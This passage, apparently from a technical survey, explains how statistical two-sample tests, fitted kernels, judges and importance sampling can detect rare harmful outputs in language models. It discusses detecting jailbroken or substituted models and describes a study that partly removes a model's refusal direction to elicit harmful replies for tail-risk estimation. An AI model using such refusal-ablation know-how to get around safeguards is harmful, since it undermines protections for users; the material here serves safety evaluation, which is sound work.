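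Testing each prompt separately works better here. With 25 tests, each must run at the 0.2% level to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. This is a Bonferroni correction, which Gao and colleagues use to combine their three sets of prompts. By the normal approximation, which is optimistic this far into the tail, each prompt needs about 163 replies, or about 4,100 in total. Counting failures with a perfect judge needs about 50 replies per prompt, or 1,250 in total, because the other 24 prompts contribute no failures to either side.

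The same number of failures is easier to detect, though, when they are concentrated in one prompt. The failures in this example are 0.4% of all outputs. If the model spread them evenly over the 25 prompts, the averaged test would need 25 times as many outputs, about 290,000 from each side. This is because the averaged MMD² depends on the squares of the per-prompt failure rates, and the square of one 10% rate is 25 times the sum of the squares of 25 rates of 0.4%.

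All of these calculations use the failure rate on the evaluator's own prompts. If a model fails only on requests that the evaluator never sends, ε is zero in the test, and neither a kernel nor a judge will detect the failures.

### Which rates are possible

The kernel test is known to need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². Chatterjee and Bhattacharya analyse the same mixture of P and F, with a failure rate that shrinks as the sample grows, ε = h/√N, where N is the total number of outputs on both sides. As N grows, power converges to a limit that depends on h and approaches 1 as h increases. The signal in their limiting formula is h²M², which equals the signal derived above multiplied by N. In both main examples, a 1% failure rate with 18,600 total outputs and a 0.1% rate with 1.86 million, h is 1.36 and the power is the same.

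Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's test combines several kernels, which raises its power in their simulations but doesn't change the √N rate. Narrowing the bandwidth as the sample grows doesn't help either, because the smallest detectable share of a fixed contaminant then falls more slowly than with a fixed bandwidth, according to a result by Anderson and others that Gretton and colleagues cite.

*Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal, 2024) helps to answer whether the square is a weakness of MMD or of the problem itself. Flow cytometry measures millions of blood cells one at a time, and doctors may use it to check whether a sample contains a tiny share of tumour cells. The researchers first work out what is possible when the analyst knows both distributions, P for healthy cells and F for the rare ones, and then build a test that learns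 them from labelled examples.

If healthy cells can have any measurement that a tumour cell can have, the smallest detectable share is of order n^−0.5. This is the same rate as for MMD, even though the analyst knows everything about both distributions. For 50% power at the 5% level, their formula implies

n ≈ 2.7 / (ε² σ²)

where σ² is the χ² distance between F and P. The square is therefore unavoidable when the reference can produce the same outputs as the failures, but the constant can be much smaller than for a general kernel. For example, if every failure belongs to a type that makes up 1% of the reference's outputs, and looks like any other output of that type, σ² is 99. At ε = 1%, n is then about 270, compared with 9,300 for the Gaussian kernel in the example.

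If tumour cells fall in a region that healthy cells never occupy, the smallest detectable share is of order n^−1. A single cell in that region shows that tumour cells are present, so the analyst needs only enough cells to expect a few tumour cells among them. Detecting failures that are ten times rarer then takes ten times as many observations instead of a hundred times as many. Gaucher and colleagues describe a smooth transition between the two rates for regions that healthy cells rarely enter and tumour cells enter only some of the time.

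Many safety failures are probably close to this second case. A well-behaved reference model should almost never explain how to make a nerve agent, so one such reply is strong evidence of a difference. Although a faster rate is possible here, a test with a fixed general kernel still needs samples in proportion to 1/ε² because it averages that reply with thousands of ordinary ones.

The faster rate requires knowing what a failure would look like. Gaucher and colleagues note that without examples of F, contamination detection reduces to two-sample testing. An evaluator who has no such examples and can't describe the failure has to use a general test, which needs more samples.

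### Tests with partly substituted models

Auditors of model services have run experiments that resemble rare failures, because a partial swap, in which a cheaper model answers some of the requests, produces the mixture described above. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested partial swaps with Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, mixing replies from the full-precision weights with replies from 8-bit versions. They used the Hamming kernel, 25 Wikipedia prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens, and estimated power from 100 simulations.

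When the 8-bit version wrote every reply, Gao and colleagues had measured a power of 1.00 for both models with 250 replies from each side. Cai and colleagues found that when it wrote 20% of them, power fell to about 5%, no better than the false positive rate. That is a dramatic drop for a fifth of the traffic, but the square explains it. Suppose the MMD² is five standard deviations above zero with full substitution, which gives a power above 99%. At 20% it is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 standard deviations, and power is about 7%. (The experiment agrees with the square but can't confirm the exponent, since a steeper fall would look the same at 20%.)

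Jailbreaking prompts change replies much more than quantization, whose effect is subtle. Zhu and colleagues tested mixtures with 100 replies from each side, and the Hamming test's average power against these prompts was about 0.8. Its power therefore presumably passed 50% when roughly a fifth of the replies came from the jailbroken model. If the ε² rule holds down to small shares, detecting a jailbreak in 1% of replies would take 20² = 400 times as many replies, or about 40,000 from each side.

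Samples that large also make the test sensitive to harmless differences. The derivation assumes that the tested model differs from the reference only in its failures, which is never true of a new version of a model. To detect a 1% failure rate with M² = 0.5, the test must detect an MMD² of 0.00005. A harmless change in style produces the same value if it moves the mean embedding by 0.007. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a shift of 0.0007 is enough.

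Even the hardware may matter at this scale. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of graphics card and compared 100 replies from each. The Hamming test reported a difference 14% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B and 8% of the time for Gemma 2 9B, though its nominal false positive rate was 5%. Some of this excess could be because the test was imperfectly calibrated. But if the hardware caused the excess for Llama, the test would report a difference almost every time with about 1,000 replies from each card.

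## Kernels fitted to the data

The number of outputs a test needs depends on how well the kernel suits the failure, and an evaluator often doesn't know in advance which kernel will suit it best. One option is to try many kernels on a sample of outputs and keep the one that separates the two models best.

### The power criterion

Choosing the kernel with the largest MMD² estimate sounds sensible but works badly. Multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 without changing the test, because the shuffled estimates grow by the same factor. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* instead uses a criterion based on power. When the two distributions differ, the estimate from n outputs per side is roughly normal, with mean MMD² and standard deviation σ/√n. If the test's threshold is r/n, its power is about

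Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term dominates when n is large, so the most powerful kernel is roughly the one with the highest value of

J = MMD²/σ

J can also be written in terms of the witness function w. MMD² is the average of w over the reference outputs minus its average over the tested model's outputs, and σ is 2√(Var w(x) + Var w(y)). A kernel therefore has a high J if the average of its witness function differs a lot between the models and the function varies little within each.

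For model A, which gives harmful help 1% of the time, MMD² is 0.0002 with the same-category kernel and 0.0001 with the harm-indicator kernel. The corresponding values of J are 0.014 and 0.050. Maximising J instead of MMD² therefore picks the harm-indicator kernel, which is the right one here.

J is less reliable for very small differences, because the second term then matters too. For model A with 1,000 outputs and the same-category kernel, the second term is more than ten times the first. An evaluator looking for rare failures is often in this situation.

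The paper tests the criterion on points that form a 5 × 5 grid of clusters. The clusters are round in one distribution and stretched diagonally in the other, so the distributions differ at the scale of a single cluster, while most of the distance between points comes from the grid. With 500 points from each distribution, the median heuristic always gave too large a bandwidth. Maximising MMD² often gave a bandwidth with low power, but maximising the estimated J was close to optimal.

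### Separate samples for fitting and testing

Among thousands of candidate kernels, some will separate any two samples by chance. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) points out that the test will therefore report a difference far too often if the evaluator runs it on the same outputs used to fit the kernel. Shuffling the outputs doesn't fix this unless the evaluator also refits the kernel after every shuffle, which could mean training a neural network 1,000 times.

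The usual solution is to split the outputs, fit the kernel on one part, and run an ordinary permutation test on the other. The kernel doesn't depend on the second part, so the cap on false positives holds. For combinations of a fixed set of kernels, *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) studies an alternative that uses all the data for both fitting and testing, and corrects the threshold for the reuse.

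Splitting the data greatly reduces the test's power when failures are rare. With 1,000 outputs from model A, an even split leaves about five harmful outputs for fitting and five for testing. Even if the fitting produced the harm-indicator kernel, the test would need six harmful outputs to reject the null hypothesis, and its power would be about 38%, compared with 93% without a split. A smaller training sample leaves more outputs for the test but makes a good kernel harder to find.

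### Deep kernels

A Gaussian kernel has only its bandwidth to fit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, fit a whole neural network g, using the kernel

k(x, y) = [(1 − β) · κ(g(x), g(y)) + β] · q(x, y)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's outputs, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original data, and β is a small positive number. Training adjusts g, β and both bandwidths in small steps that increase the estimated J. The β · q(x, y) term keeps the whole kernel characteristic, and the factor q also stops the network from treating very distant inputs as similar.

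The network lets the kernel measure similarity differently in different regions. In a version of the cluster problem where each cluster is stretched in its own direction, no single bandwidth suits all the clusters, but a deep kernel can adapt to each.

Liu and colleagues compared deep kernels with Gaussian kernels whose bandwidth was also chosen to maximise J, and with classifier tests. A classifier test trains a classifier to guess which sample an item came from, and detects a difference if the classifier is right about new items significantly more than half the time. The table shows each test's power at the 5% significance level.

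| Comparison | Classifier accuracy | Gaussian, fitted bandwidth | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated digits, 200 images each | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Real and generated digits, 400 images each | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons, 3,000 each | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Two test sets of photographs, about 1,000 each | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

The deep kernel helped a great deal with images but hardly at all with the collision data, which had only four variables. The images came from a standard test set and a later attempt to recreate it, and an earlier classifier test had found no difference between the two. Deep kernels can detect differences that another test misses, but a positive result doesn't show whether the difference matters.

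Classifier tests are a special case of MMD. Liu and colleagues show that the distance of a classifier's accuracy from one half equals the MMD with a kernel that is 1/4 when the classifier assigns both items to the first sample and 0 otherwise. Apart from the constant, this is the harm-indicator kernel with "looks like it came from this model" in place of "harmful". It discards information by ignoring how confident the classifier is. Across four datasets, average power was 0.55 for this kernel with ordinary classifier training and 0.76 for the deep kernel trained to maximise J.

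Training a deep kernel can give different results from different random starting points. Leman and colleagues reduce this problem by training several kernels and averaging them. Their method also requires a third part of the data, which they use to choose the best version from each training run.

### Combining many kernels

An evaluator can avoid splitting the data by fixing a collection of kernels in advance, such as ten Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths, and using all of them. Running ten separate tests at the 5% level would produce too many false alarms, so the combined test needs a correction.

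MMDAgg, a method by Schrab and colleagues, runs one test per kernel and reports a difference if any of them does. Each test must therefore use a level stricter than 5% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. MMDAgg uses a second batch of resampled data to estimate how often at least one test would give a false alarm, and adjusts the tests' common level until that rate is 5%. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) runs it with 1,999 resamples in each batch and 50 steps of repeated halving to find the level. A Bonferroni correction would be stricter than necessary, because kernels with similar bandwidths tend to give false alarms on the same samples.

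MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues, merges the estimates into one number before testing. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) describes it as a "soft maximum". If M is a kernel's MMD² estimate, scaled so that different kernels are comparable, the fused statistic is

(1/b) · log(average of exp(b · M) over the kernels)

With two kernels whose scaled estimates are 1 and 3, the fused statistic is close to their average of 2 when b is very small, 2.43 when b is 1, and 2.93 when b is 10. The evaluator runs a single permutation test and recomputes the fused statistic after each shuffle. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains that a plain maximum increases as kernels are added, whether or not they are relevant. The maxima from the shuffled data also increase, so the false positive rate would stay correct, but the higher threshold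 can reduce power.

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya combine the estimates in a third way, accounting for how strongly the estimates vary together when the distributions are equal. Estimates from two nearly identical bandwidths therefore don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

Combining general kernels doesn't remove the 1/ε² rate, but an evaluator can run one test with the harm-indicator kernel and another with a Gaussian kernel on embeddings. With a Bonferroni correction for the two tests, the harm-indicator test needs seven harmful outputs instead of six to reject, and its power against model A with 1,000 outputs falls only from 93% to 87%. This small loss of power lets the evaluator also detect broad changes that the judge wasn't asked about.

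### Deregularised MMD

Another approach keeps the kernel's features but raises the weight of those with small eigenvalues. Deregularised MMD (DrMMD) replaces the weight λⱼ, up to a constant factor, with

λⱼ / (λⱼ + ρ)

where ρ is a positive number. With ρ = 0.01, the eigenvalues 0.24, 0.13 and 0.04 from the earlier example become weights of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.80. A much finer feature with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 gets a weight of about 0.01, so the first feature outweighs it by a factor of about 97 instead of 2,400. As ρ approaches zero, all the weights approach 1 and DrMMD approaches the χ² distance. When ρ is very large, the weights are proportional to the eigenvalues again, as in ordinary MMD. Raising the weight of fine features also raises their noise, so the smallest ρ isn't always the best.

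*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) compares DrMMD with ordinary MMD on a particle physics benchmark. The reference energies follow an exponential distribution, with density proportional to 2000 · exp(−x). The alternative adds a narrow bump of size k at energy 4, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Physicists use such bumps to model an unknown particle.

This benchmark is the mixture of P and F from the calculations on rare failures, with a share of bump events ε = k/(2000 + k), which is 1% for k = 20 and 4.8% for k = 100. With 1,000 energies from each side, DrMMD had the highest power of any single test at every bump size, and its power rose to 0.96. Ordinary MMD had low power for small bumps. A test based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence also did well on small bumps but stopped improving above k = 40.

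The bump would be even easier to detect for someone who knew its location. Fewer than one in 1,000 reference energies lie between 3.98 and 4.02, while a bump of size 20 would put about ten there. DrMMD doesn't require the location, which makes it attractive for detecting failures that cluster tightly where the reference has few outputs. However, the benchmark is one-dimensional, and DrMMD shouldn't be expected to have the same power on embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

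The results were different for smooth changes. Ribero and colleagues also tested uniform distributions with ripples of varying height, in one and two dimensions, using 500 points per sample. Ordinary MMD did best, as theory predicts for this problem. A test that aggregated all their statistics, much as MMDAgg aggregates kernels, came second, and DrMMD was not far behind MMD. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a failure would be a narrow bump or a smooth shift is probably safer using such an aggregate.

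Sang, Lin and Zhu (2025), in *Integral-Operator-Based Spectral Algorithms for Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, study a wider family of reweightings that apply when the reference distribution is known exactly. One of them drops all features below a cut-off. In their simulations, tests using these reweightings usually matched existing methods and sometimes beat them, so the exact form of the reweighting may not matter much.

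### The easiest difference may be harmless

Fitting favours whatever separates the samples most easily, and for two versions of a language model that could be formatting or length. Suppose the reference version never gives harmful help and uses bullet points in 50% of its replies, while the new version gives harmful help in 1% and uses bullet points in 57%. For a kernel with a single feature, J is the difference in the feature's average divided by 2√(variance in the reference + variance in the tested model). A kernel whose only feature is whether a reply gives harmful help has a J of 0.05, and so does a kernel whose only feature is whether a reply contains bullet points. With a slightly larger change in formatting, the criterion would choose the bullet-point kernel. A change in average length of about one-seventh of a standard deviation would also give a J of 0.05.

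With unlimited data, a flexible kernel could detect changes in both harm and bullet points. If the two features are independent, the weighted sum that maximizes J gives harm about seven times the weight of bullet points. But 1,000 training outputs from the new version would contain only about ten harmful replies, perhaps all about different things, and about 570 replies with bullet points, so fitting will almost certainly make the kernel sensitive to bullet points first.

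The best evidence for this problem comes from images. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* examined a generator of handwritten digits. People could tell its images from real ones only 52.4% of the time, but a program could trivially separate the two sets by artefacts in individual pixels. The researchers had to round every pixel to black or white to make the comparison interesting.

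Rounding the pixels is an example of restricting the features. If a map T removes bullet points, headings and other markup from replies before the kernel compares them, the fitted kernel can't depend on that markup directly. An evaluator could go further and fit only the weights of a few judge scores. This also lowers the risk of overfitting, since fitting ten weights takes far less data than fitting a neural network. But some unwanted information usually remains. Removing the bullet points from a list doesn't remove its short sentences, and a judge may give tidy replies better scores.

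The evaluator can also inspect the fitted kernel. After rounding the pixels, the same researchers fitted a Gaussian kernel with a separate weight for each pixel. The test with this kernel gave a p-value of 0.001 or less in all 100 repetitions. At the 1% level, a kernel with a single fitted bandwidth had 57% power, and one with the median heuristic bandwidth had 42%. The largest weights were around the edges of the images and along a vertical line in the centre. Sorting the images by the witness function showed that the generator made slightly too many slanted strokes and too few upright 1s. Counting how often each digit appeared would have missed this, because the overall mix of digits was normal.

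Mitsuzawa and colleagues use this to select variables. They maximise the estimated J while penalising the sum of the weights, which pushes the weights of irrelevant variables towards zero. The procedure should find the discriminating variables, which they define as all those outside the largest group that has the same joint distribution in both samples and is independent of all the other variables. They prove that this division is unique. The definition includes variables whose individual distributions match but whose joint distribution differs. For example, a judge might score replies for confidence and for factual error, and each score might have the same distribution in both models. If the scores are independent in the reference model but the new model is most confident when it is wrong, both variables are discriminating.

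However, the selected variables are useful for safety only if they include the one that measures harm. A strong penalty could keep the weight on bullet points and remove the weight on harm. One remedy would be to remove each harmless difference once it is found and refit the kernel, with a fresh test sample or a corrected threshold each time. The witness function has a similar limitation. If the kernel learned the formatting change, the outputs with the most extreme witness values will be examples of that change.

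### Fitting on known failures

The most direct way to answer the objection is to fit the kernel on labelled failures. The evaluator trains it to separate ordinary reference outputs from known failures before collecting any outputs from the tested model. None of the tested model's outputs are needed for training, and half of the training data can be failures even if that model fails once in 10,000 replies.

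The labelled failures should resemble the harmless outputs in everything except harm. If all the failures come from jailbreaking prompts, for example, the fitted kernel may separate outputs by the topics of those prompts rather than by harm. Fitting the kernel to harmful and harmless replies to the same prompts, with similar length and formatting, would reduce this problem.

Fitting a kernel also requires enough examples of the change it should detect. Chang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Change-Point Detection with Auxiliary Deep Generative Models*, used J to choose among 20 bandwidths for the 5 × 5 cluster problem. Power dropped significantly when they had only 200 points from the changed distribution instead of 10,000. Choosing the bandwidth with many artificial points, drawn from clusters slightly less stretched than the real ones, recovered much of the lost power. They could construct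 those points because they knew what the change looked like. For real data, they train a generative model to produce artificial examples close to normal data. A safety evaluator could have a language model write failures for the same purpose, though the kernel would then depend on how realistic those failures are.

Variety among the examples also causes difficulty. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained deep kernels to distinguish human-written from machine-written paragraphs. The table shows power after training on 1,000 paragraphs, with machine text from one, two or three language models available at the time.

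| Source of machine text | Deep kernel | MMD-MP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Small GPT-Neo | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT and small GPT-Neo | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT, small GPT-Neo and large GPT-Neo | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The ordinary deep kernel's power drops only partly because GPT-Neo's text is harder to detect. Its power averaged 0.82 when ChatGPT and small GPT-Neo were tested separately, but was only 0.74 when they were tested together.

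Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the term E[k(y, y′)] in MMD², the average similarity within the machine text. Maximising J favours kernels that make all machine texts similar to each other, even when they come from models with very different styles. The distortions this requires also affect the human texts, so the kernel values vary more and the estimate becomes unstable. Their method, MMD-MP, omits E[k(y, y′)] during training and maximises E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] divided by its standard deviation. The final test still uses the ordinary MMD. More data also helps, since the gap for ChatGPT and small GPT-Neo shrank to 0.86 against 0.90 with 3,100 training paragraphs.

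Safety failures are at least as varied as the styles of different language models. A leaked password, instructions for a weapon and encouragement of self-harm have little in common, and a kernel fitted to give them high similarity could easily become unstable. To avoid this, an evaluator could use MMD-MP's training objective, or fit one kernel for each kind of failure and combine them with MMDAgg.

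Neither option guarantees that the kernel will detect a new kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues also trained on text from ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-2, then tested on text from three other language models. Power was 0.32 to 0.51 for the ordinary deep kernel and 0.60 to 0.78 for MMD-MP. The text from those three models was still the same sort as the training text, but a new kind of safety failure may resemble the failures in the training data much less.

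## Giving failures more weight and estimating their probability

An evaluator who has a judge, but too few examples of failures to train a kernel, can take a general kernel k and multiply it by a weight for each output:

k_w(x, y) = w(x) · w(y) · k(x, y)

The weighted kernel k_w has features w(x)φ(x), so its mean embedding is E[w(x)φ(x)]. Multiplying each output's probability by w(x) and then applying k gives the same average, so the MMD under k_w is the distance under k between the two distributions after each is multiplied by w. Kusano, Fukumizu and Hiraoka (2016), in *Persistence weighted Gaussian kernel for topological data analysis*, prove this equivalence for diagrams that record the holes in a shape, where a low weight reduces the influence of short-lived holes, which are usually noise.

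Weather forecasters, like safety evaluators, care about rare, harmful outcomes. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, use weighted kernels to judge forecasts of rainfall that could cause floods, and their measure of the gap between a forecast and the truth is a squared MMD. A more recent review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), recommends such weights wherever some outcomes matter far more than others. Allen and colleagues point out that outcomes with a weight of zero don't affect the comparison. If w is 0 for every reply that the judge labels safe, the test can't detect any change among those replies.

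The weighted probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the evaluator should leave them that way. Allen and colleagues also describe a version that rescales them to add up to 1, but it compares only the mix of high-impact outcomes, not how common they are. Comparing only the harmful replies from each sample has the same problem, because a model that gave ten times as many harmful replies, of the same kinds as before, would pass.

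Without rescaling, the weighted kernel detects differences in both the rate and the kind of harm. In the earlier example, which the harm-indicator kernel can't detect, one model gives weapon instructions as often as the other gives rude replies. If both models have a harm rate of 1%, w = h (1 for harmful outputs and 0 for others), and the base kernel is a Gaussian on embeddings, the average similarity might be 0.9 within each kind of harmful reply and 0.5 between the two kinds. MMD² is then 0.01² × (0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5) = 0.00008, which is small, but the ordinary replies no longer add noise to it.

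### How large a weight

In the example with three kinds of output, the same-category kernel scored model B's harmless shift at 0.02 and model A's 1% of harmful help at only 0.0002. If harmful help has weight W and the other two categories have weight 1, model A's MMD² becomes 0.01² + W² × 0.01². Model B produces no harmful help, so its score stays at 0.02. The scores are equal when W² = 199, or W ≈ 14.1. For a model with 0.1% harmful help, W would have to be about 141, so no fixed weight makes the scores equal at every rate of harmful help.

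A larger weight also makes the estimate noisier. When the permutation test shuffles the labels, the number of harmful outputs in each group varies by chance, and the weight multiplies that variation too. The table shows the effect for model A with 1,000 outputs from each side. The standard deviation is calculated across the estimates from the shuffled data.

| Weight on harmful help | MMD² | Standard deviation | MMD² in standard deviations |
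|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.0026 | 0.0014 | 1.9 |
| 14.1 | 0.020 | 0.0031 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

Up to a weight of about 5, nearly all the noise comes from refusals and safe help, so raising the weight adds very little noise. Beyond about 14, most of the noise comes from the harmful outputs themselves, so signal and noise grow together. Only the ratio between weights affects the test, so using a very large W is practically equivalent to using the harm-indicator kernel.

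The weights don't prevent an alarm for model B, though. All of its outputs and all of the reference's have the same weight, so the weighting only multiplies the kernel by a constant, which never changes the test. Only a weight of exactly zero on refusals and safe help would prevent the alarm.

### Extreme outputs and unbounded kernels

If a kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, as a Gaussian kernel's do, M² can't exceed 2. A share ε of failures can then produce an MMD of at most about 1.4ε, however extreme the failures are. Statisticians consider this limit an advantage when they fit models to imperfect data. *MiniMMD* (2026) lists the limited influence of a small contaminated fraction among the attractions of fitting by MMD, and *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) relies on the same property of bounded kernels. The limit is a drawback in a safety check,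 where the small contaminated fraction is what the evaluator wants to find.

An unbounded kernel removes the cap on how much a single failure can add to the MMD. Suppose an agent that should pay $10 per bill sends $10,000 by mistake once in 10,000 payments. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of $10 barely distinguishes this mistake from a payment of $100, because both amounts have practically zero similarity to $10. With the kernel x·y, the MMD between this agent and one that always pays $10 is the difference between their mean payments, about $1, and it grows with the size of the mistake.

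With an unbounded kernel, a distribution has a mean embedding only if its tails are light enough for its average features to exist. For a weighted Gaussian kernel, the average weight has to be finite. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Unbounded Characteristic and Universal Kernels*, work out when such kernels can distinguish all the distributions that have mean embeddings. Their results imply that the exponential kernel, exp(x·y), can distinguish all of the distributions for which it has mean embeddings.

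That guarantee applies to exact distributions, and a test on samples can still miss the difference. About 90% of samples of 1,000 payments would contain no mistakes, and no kernel can detect a mistake that isn't in the sample. A single mistake wouldn't be enough to show a difference either. It would dominate the estimate, but every shuffle puts it in one group or the other, so the shuffled estimates would be about as large as the original.

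### Comparing quantiles instead of averages

A rare failure has little effect on the averages that MMD compares, but a large effect on the highest quantiles. (The 0.99 quantile of a set of scores is the value that 99% of them don't exceed.) Naslidnyk, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics*, build distances from quantiles. They project every output onto a random direction in the kernel's feature space, which gives each output a single number, and compare the quantiles of these numbers between the two samples. They then average the differences over several directions, or take the largest. The analyst can also weight the quantile levels, for example to count only the top few percent.

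This could help with rare failures. Suppose a judge's harmfulness scores for the reference are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, and the tested model's scores are the same except that a share ε of its replies score 1.

| Failure rate | Squared difference in means | Squared difference in quantiles, averaged over levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000072 | 0.0049 |
| 0.1% | 0.00000072 | 0.00049 |

Making the failures ten times rarer divides the squared difference in means by 100 but the quantile distance by only 10. The quantiles differ by about 0.7 in the top fraction ε of the distribution and barely differ below it, so the average squared difference between them is about ε × 0.7². With these scores, a permutation test on the quantile distance should need only about six failures in the sample, roughly as many as a test that counts failures.

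This advantage depends on a score that separates failures from everything else, and a random direction in feature space usually won't do that. In one of Naslidnyk and colleagues' experiments, 15% of the galaxy images in one sample came from a class that was absent from the other. The version of their distance that includes an MMD term performed almost exactly like MMD. Their version that requires less computation did slightly better than an approximation of MMD that requires a similar amount.

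Quantile distances did better in other experiments. Naslidnyk and colleagues used a cubic polynomial kernel to compare a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution of the same mean and variance. MMD couldn't distinguish them at any sample size, because with this kernel it compares only the first three moments, which are the same for both distributions. The quantile tests gained power as the samples grew. The researchers also drew 200 points from each of two normal distributions that differed in the variance of three coordinates. As they raised the dimension from 32 to 512, the averaged quantile distance lost power more slowly than every other method, including the full MMD.

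Another advantage is that the faster version takes on the order of n log² n steps for n outputs, instead of n². For the 930,000 outputs that a general kernel needed at a failure rate of 0.1%, that is roughly 180 million steps, compared with about 865 billion for MMD. The PhD thesis *Scalable Kernel-Based Distances for Statistical Inference and Integration* (Naslidnyk, 2026) is also about kernel distances that can be computed efficiently.

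### What an imperfect judge costs

Harm weights, harm scores and harm counts all depend on the judge. Suppose it catches every failure but also wrongly flags a share f of ordinary outputs. The reference never fails, and the tested model fails at a rate ε much smaller than f. The judge then flags about f of the reference's outputs and f + ε of the tested model's, and the gap between the two observed shares has a standard deviation of about √(2f/n). For 50% power at the 5% level, ε has to equal 1.645 of these standard deviations, which gives

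n ≈ 5.4 f / ε²

With f = 1% and ε = 0.1%, this is about 54,000 outputs from each side, or about 57,000 if we include the noise from the failures themselves. A perfect judge would need 5,000. With the imperfect judge, the number again scales as 1/ε², because false flags vary by chance just as ordinary outputs do under a general kernel. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the same judge would need about 5.4 million outputs from each side, and a perfect one 50,000.

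False flags matter much less when they are no more common than failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary outputs needs about 8,000 outputs from each side, while one that wrongly flags 10% needs about 600,000. Missed failures usually increase the required number less than false flags do. Missing half of the failures doubles it if the judge never raises a false flag, and roughly quadruples it if false flags far outnumber correct ones.

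More sampling doesn't help if the judge errs more often on one model than on the other. If a new writing style raises the false-flag rate from 1% to 1.1%, the flagged shares look the same as they would with a real failure rate of 0.1%.

Rereading the flagged replies is often the remedy that takes the least work. With 5,000 outputs from each model, the judge in the main example would flag about 50 of the reference's replies and 55 of the tested model's. A careful reader who doesn't know which model wrote each reply should find about five real failures among these 105, all from the tested model, which is enough to raise an alarm. Without this check, the evaluation would need roughly 100,000 extra outputs.

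### Importance sampling

An evaluator can also estimate the failure rate directly, without comparing two distributions. Plain sampling is slow when failures are rare. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁴ to within about 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes around a million replies.

Importance sampling draws the replies from a different model that fails more often and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability that the tested model writes reply x, and q(x) is the probability that the substitute writes it, then

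ε = E[h(x) · p(x)/q(x)], with x drawn from q

Each harmful reply is weighted by how likely the tested model was to write it, relative to the substitute. Suppose the tested model fails once in 10,000 replies, the substitute fails half the time, and every harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under the substitute. Of 500 replies from the substitute, about 250 are harmful and each counts as 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is about 4.5% of that value. Sampling directly from the tested model would take about 5 million replies to reach the same precision.

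Real savings are much smaller because the ratios p(x)/q(x) vary enormously. The ratio for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so a ratio of 0.9 per token becomes about 0.00003 over 100 tokens. If a few replies have ratios far above the rest, the estimate depends mostly on whether the sample includes them. The best substitute model would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the tested model, but sampling from it directly is infeasible.

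Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, approximate it by steering. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing, and partly remove it while the model generates text. To keep the steered copy close to the original, they either mix the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. After the switch, the token ratios are 1, so their product stops changing. They use 10% of the prompts to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

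They first showed how much checking only one reply per request can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models, collected 10,000 replies to each request, and had a judge model score them. The table compares these results with those from a single reply per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply: one reply each | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
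|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, a harmful reply appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. However, the right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flags safe replies much less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

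Importance sampling with 1,000 replies per request mostly agreed with the estimates from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from only 500. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the behaviour was rarest.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful reply on average, so they provide only a noisy estimate for comparison. The comparison also excludes requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful replies. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by plain sampling. Estimates can also be too low if the tested model can fail in a way that its steered copy almost never does.

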